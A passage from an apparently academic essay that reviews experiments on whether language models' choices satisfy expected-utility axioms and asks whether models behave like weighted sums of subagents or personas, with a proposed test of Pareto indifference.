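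*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tested one small model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on a range of gambles over three fixed outcomes, plotting each gamble as a point in a triangle. Under expected utility, equally good gambles lie on parallel straight lines. The model's choices fit neither this pattern nor prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) computed utility functions for money from models' decisions about contracts and found every model risk-averse. That calculation assumes expected utility, so it describes the shape of the utility function without testing the axioms.

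Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested each axiom separately:

- For completeness, they offered a choice such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow in both orders and allowed the answer "Indifferent".
- For transitivity, they compared three options in pairs, for instance a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs one and a silence that costs one.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble on $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble only once.
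- For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the choice changed.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, across model families and sizes. However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain. Those scores mostly measure whether a model can follow this instruction and compare expected values, so they are weak evidence of its own preferences.

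The continuity test is also weak because, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions rule out nothing when the set of options is finite. An agent that refused every gamble with any chance of $10 would still pass, because it would switch once, when the chance of $30 reached 100%.

A simple choice between sums of money can be hard to interpret. Tak and colleagues quote the reasoning of Qwen-3-4B, a small model, as it chose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer because it cannot receive money, but then picked the $30.

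### Where the choices are least stable

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by an expected return and a measure of risk. Every model always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. The models were less consistent when the choice should have made no difference. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

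| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options alike | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The last column reports a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Adding an investment that nobody should want changed how strongly most models favoured one of the other two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent.

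This helps to reconcile the results on rewording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, changed the labels and the phrasing, and placed the questions inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But the outcomes ranged from a kayak to an asteroid impact, and over a range that wide the correlation can be high even if many outcomes of similar value switch order. Harsanyi's theorem depends on those close cases, because Pareto indifference applies to pairs of lotteries that are equally good to every subagent.

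Tak and colleagues treat sensitivity to the order of the options more strictly than Mazeika and colleagues do, counting a choice that flips with the order as a failure of completeness. The models they tested could answer "Indifferent", so indifference is a less plausible explanation for always answering "A" in their experiment.

Another kind of test elicits numbers from models instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable utility function measured in dollars can reproduce the average of a model's numerical judgements, and finds that the judgements are not self-consistent.

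### One ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for inconsistencies that random noise can't explain. Seven models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compared every pair of items from lists of 50. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

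The test checks whether a model's choices fit a single ranking blurred by the same kind of noise for every item. If they do, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models fell short of this by more than chance could explain. The shortfall was still statistically significant for every model on every task when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed.

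Such a shortfall can occur without a cycle. Suppose A's utility has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B's and C's have means of 1 and 0 and hardly vary. The Thurstonian model then predicts that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C almost always, and A beats C only 75% of the time. This breaks Chawla and colleagues' condition, even though the means still rank A above B and B above C. Mazeika and colleagues' method can therefore fit some of these shortfalls, because it gives each outcome its own standard deviation.

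A utility function can't represent a true cycle of preferences, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Part of the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues may come from model size, since their largest model had 405 billion parameters and they found that cycles are rarer in larger models.

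Chawla and colleagues propose that a model answers each question by drawing at random from several consistent rankings. They fitted such mixtures and estimated how many rankings each model effectively needed. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and the estimate for a crowd of human respondents was 2.6. They claim only that models behave as if they drew from several rankings, not that a network contains them.

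These rankings may not be subagents with different values. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took almost five rankings, and population is a question of fact, so some rankings may be different mistakes. Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one ranking to fit on three of the four tasks but also failed the noise test, so multiple rankings can't explain those failures. In simulations, the fitting method was reliable with up to four rankings and less reliable with five.

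If Chawla and colleagues are right, Harsanyi's second premise fails even though every part has consistent preferences. Suppose that three subagents have these utilities:

| Option | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that adds its subagents' utilities is indifferent among all three options. An agent that picks one subagent at random for each question chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, so no weighted sum of the subagents' utilities can represent them.

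### Do the preferences extend beyond the questions?

A model's choices in one setting may not match its behaviour in another. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still being asked to choose, so this result may not extend to settings where they aren't.

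Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they seemed to prefer. They fitted utilities for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94% average accuracy. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work was judged best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

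Independent AI judges, who didn't see the promised outcome, preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The tasks did leave room for improvement, because the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do well. The promised outcome could also affect quality, because models produced worse work when success would fund something harmful.

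Even if a model has no reason to believe in a fictional sponsor, the experiment shows that a utility function fitted to its answers may describe only how it answers such questions. In that case, Harsanyi's theorem would apply to the answers, and a weighted sum that fits them would not predict what the model does in a long task.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, as did those of larger models generally. By Jackson and Yariv's result, a weighted sum of the utilities of subagents with widely spread discount factors would produce this pattern, but so would imitation of human writers, since people also discount hyperbolically. Millner and Heal's objection also applies, because one-off questions don't show whether the model would abandon a plan.

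### Can personas and shards rank lotteries?

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each persona. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. So one network can produce clearly different rankings of the same outcomes.

Personas can also choose between lotteries. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3 a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with an expected value up to 15% higher or lower. Without any emotional prompt, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly when its expected value passed the certain sum. When the prompt asked it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. This needn't violate the axioms, because a very cautious expected-utility maximiser would also refuse these gambles, which had a 30% to 70% chance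 of paying nothing.

Overall, prompts that induced emotions modestly lowered compliance with the axioms. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning models specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent with maximising any utility function.

These experiments show what a persona prefers when it controls the model's output, but not whether it has any influence when the model speaks in its ordinary voice. The theorem requires a subagent to have that influence, and researchers have to look inside the network to test for it.

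Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network therefore holds information about how the network as a whole ranks outcomes, but a probe can't show whether the network uses this information or whether separate parts contribute to it.

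Tak and colleagues went further and added a vector associated with fear to Qwen3's internal activity. The model gambled less, although it still responded to the size of the payoff, so the vector has a causal effect on choices between lotteries. This does not show that the vector has preferences, since a drug can make an agent more cautious without ranking anything itself.

A researcher could check whether a part of a model acts like a subagent by measuring how removing it changes the model's choices over many pairs of lotteries. If the part has a utility function and a fixed weight, its effect on the model's preference between two lotteries should be proportional to the difference in the part's expected utility between them. A shard that influences choices only in some situations would fail this test when the lotteries mixed outcomes from inside and outside those situations.

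According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a page of personal notes, Ngo has suggested the stricter criterion that a part is a subagent only if it is aware of its situation and responds to it strategically. Few vectors or shards would qualify. Harsanyi's theorem requires neither awareness nor strategy, because a part satisfies the premise if it ranks lotteries consistently.

### Subagents as probability distributions

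Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the search for parts by defining a subagent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. The subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to give high log-probability to the text in their training data.

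To combine the subagents, Lee and colleagues use *logarithmic pooling*, the geometric averaging that Dietrich applied to beliefs. Suppose that the weights β1 and β2 add up to 1, and that Z is the number that rescales the results to add up to 1. In logarithms, the whole's probability P for an outcome o is then

log P(o) = β1·log P1(o) + β2·log P2(o) − log Z.

This is Harsanyi's formula with −log Z as the constant. The subagents' utilities already share a common scale, because doubling one subagent's utilities would change its probabilities and make it a different subagent.

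Suppose the robot always has time for at least one job, so there are three outcomes. With equal weights, the two ways of averaging give the following results.

| Outcome | Delivery subagent | Battery subagent | Linear average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 |
| Delivered only | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Charged only | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
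| Expected utility for each subagent | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.45 | −0.32 |

Each subagent acting alone has an expected utility of −0.36 by its own standard. Under the logarithmic pool this rises to −0.32, so both gain by joining. Each subagent likes "both" best but, because it follows its own distribution, brings it about only 90% of the time. The pool lowers the probability of any outcome that either subagent finds unlikely and moves most of that probability to "both".

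Lee and colleagues express a subagent's gain from joining as

H(Pi) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pi).

The *entropy* H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL measures how far the pool departs from the subagent's own distribution. A subagent therefore gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than its own by more than the divergence. In the example, the gain is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040.

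The formula shows why a linear average can never benefit every subagent. The entropy of an average is at least as high as the average entropy of the distributions in it. In the weighted sum of the subagents' gains, the entropy terms therefore add up to zero or less, and the divergence terms are all subtracted. If the subagents differ at all, the total is negative, so at least one of them loses. Lee and colleagues compare linear averaging to choosing a random dictator, because each subagent determines the outcome with a probability equal to its weight. A model that drew one of several rankings for each question, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, would work in much the same way.

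With only two outcomes, even the logarithmic pool can't benefit both of two different subagents. Suppose one gives "delivered" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9. The pool must lie between them, at about 0.79 with equal weights. Both subagents prefer delivery to non-delivery, so the first gains and the second loses. In general, pooling lowers the higher probability, which helps that subagent only if its probability was below one half. Pooling also raises the lower probability, which helps the other subagent only if its probability was above one half. These conditions can't both hold, since the higher probability would have to be below the lower one. A third outcome removes this obstacle because the subagents can then agree on one outcome while disagreeing about the others.

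Having three outcomes makes a shared gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each of the robot's subagents gave "both" a probability of only 0.5, its favourite single job 0.45 and the other job 0.05, each would lose by joining an equal pool. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of subagents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. They also prove that a subagent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

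These gains are separate from Pareto indifference, which the pooled utility always satisfies within one set of outcomes because it is a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues ask whether each subagent would rather join than act alone, which a weighted sum does not guarantee.

### How much does the model assume?

Lee and colleagues adopt the weighted sum as the standard way to aggregate utilities in welfare economics. They don't derive it from the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, so their model can't be evidence that networks satisfy those premises. Many networks compute their output by adding up scores and applying the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results into probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum counts as a logarithmic pool. But this follows from the network's final layer and would hold even if none of the terms in the sum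 had anything like a goal.

The choice of utility is also open to question. A forecaster can give a storm a probability of 0.9 without wanting it. Lee and colleagues rely on *active inference*, a theory in which an agent favours the outcomes it predicts for itself. That is plausible for a subagent that controls the outcome, but much less so for the part of a language model that predicts what somebody else will write. Training increases the log-probability the network assigns to text, but the trained network need not prefer likely text, just as a module need not pursue the reward that shaped it.

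The whole in this model does not maximise its utility either. It draws an outcome from the pooled distribution, so the robot fails to do both jobs about 6% of the time, although both subagents and the whole rank "both" highest. We can treat these lapses as noise, since Buchanan and Foster show that softmax choice is equivalent to adding a random shock to each option's score and choosing the option with the highest total. On this reading, the scores represent the preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to them rather than to the individual choices.

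The weighted sum also holds only for one step at a time. A language model produces text word by word, and Lee and colleagues analyse a single step, where Z is a constant. Over a whole text, Z differs from step to step and depends on the words so far. Suppose two equally weighted subagents give the only two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 and 0.9. Z is then 0.6, and dividing by it adds about 0.5 to the log-probability of every text that reaches this point. Texts that avoid the disagreement don't get this addition. If the outcomes are complete texts, the whole therefore has a preference, beyond the weighted sum, for texts on which its subagents disagreed.

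Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, so their model doesn't determine which ones a network contains. They state that their components need not match any circuit or persona in a trained model.

The same caution applies to their account of the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a model to play a benevolent character seems to make it easier to elicit the opposite character. If training gives the benevolent component more weight but barely changes the model's overall distribution, either similar components must lose weight or opposing ones must gain it. If this happens in real models, the components' weights can shift a good deal while the model's behaviour barely changes.

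### A test of Pareto indifference

Pareto indifference can be tested only by comparing the whole agent with its supposed parts, so none of this evidence bears on it directly. Hänni's proof suggests finding two lotteries that are equally good for every part and checking whether the whole agent is also indifferent between them.

Personas are the easiest parts to test, because a prompt can elicit each one separately. The researcher would first measure each persona's utilities, using both lotteries and certain outcomes, and exclude any persona that fails the axioms. The test needs only two more outcomes than personas, so four outcomes are enough for two personas, and the lotteries can be short enough to fit in a prompt.

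Suppose an assistant has a forthcoming persona and a cautious one, and a user asks how to do some electrical repairs. The personas turn out to have these utilities:

| Reply | Forthcoming persona | Cautious persona |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 |
| General advice | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Referral to an electrician | 0.2 | 1 |

Each persona is indifferent between general advice and a coin flip between full instructions and a referral, so any weighted sum of their utilities is equal for the two options. The researcher would then have the model make this choice in its ordinary voice, without mentioning either persona. If it consistently chooses general advice, it has a preference for moderation that neither persona shares.

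Indifference between these options doesn't prove that the model adds utilities, because a model that draws one persona at random for each question would be indifferent too. A second question can distinguish the two designs by offering the other two replies alongside slightly better general advice, worth 0.65 to the forthcoming persona and 0.55 to the cautious one.

| How the whole decides | General advice or the coin flip | Improved advice, full instructions or a referral |
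|---|---|---|
| Adds the utilities, with weights of 5 and 4 | Indifferent | Improved advice |
| Draws one persona for each question | Indifferent | Never the improved advice |
| Adds the utilities and has its own taste for moderation | General advice | Improved advice |

The experiment needs several safeguards, mostly because models are least reliable near indifference. Telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about 200 answers, so the usual ten are too few. Each question should appear with its options in both orders. A model that always answers "A" will then look indifferent, so the researcher must also check that it chooses the improved advice over the coin flip. This check would also reveal a preferential gap.

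The personas' utilities are measured with error, so the two lotteries will never be exactly equal for them. The researcher can change one persona's expected utility by the size of a typical error and see how far the whole's choices move. Only a preference larger than that shift counts against Pareto indifference. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, because it is unclear whether answers should agree across roles. Here, that means using the same situation and wording for the whole and for every persona, and changing only the instruction that sets the persona.

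To look for violations more systematically, the researcher could use half of the answers to fit the whole's utilities as a weighted sum of the personas' utilities. The residual of this fit shows which shifts of probability the whole should care about most if it violates the premise, and fresh answers can test those shifts. If a clear preference appears, removing or suppressing candidate parts could help decide whether the list of personas is incomplete. If the whole is indifferent in many such tests, the weighted sum has predictive value, provided the researcher kept the list of personas short and fixed it in advance.
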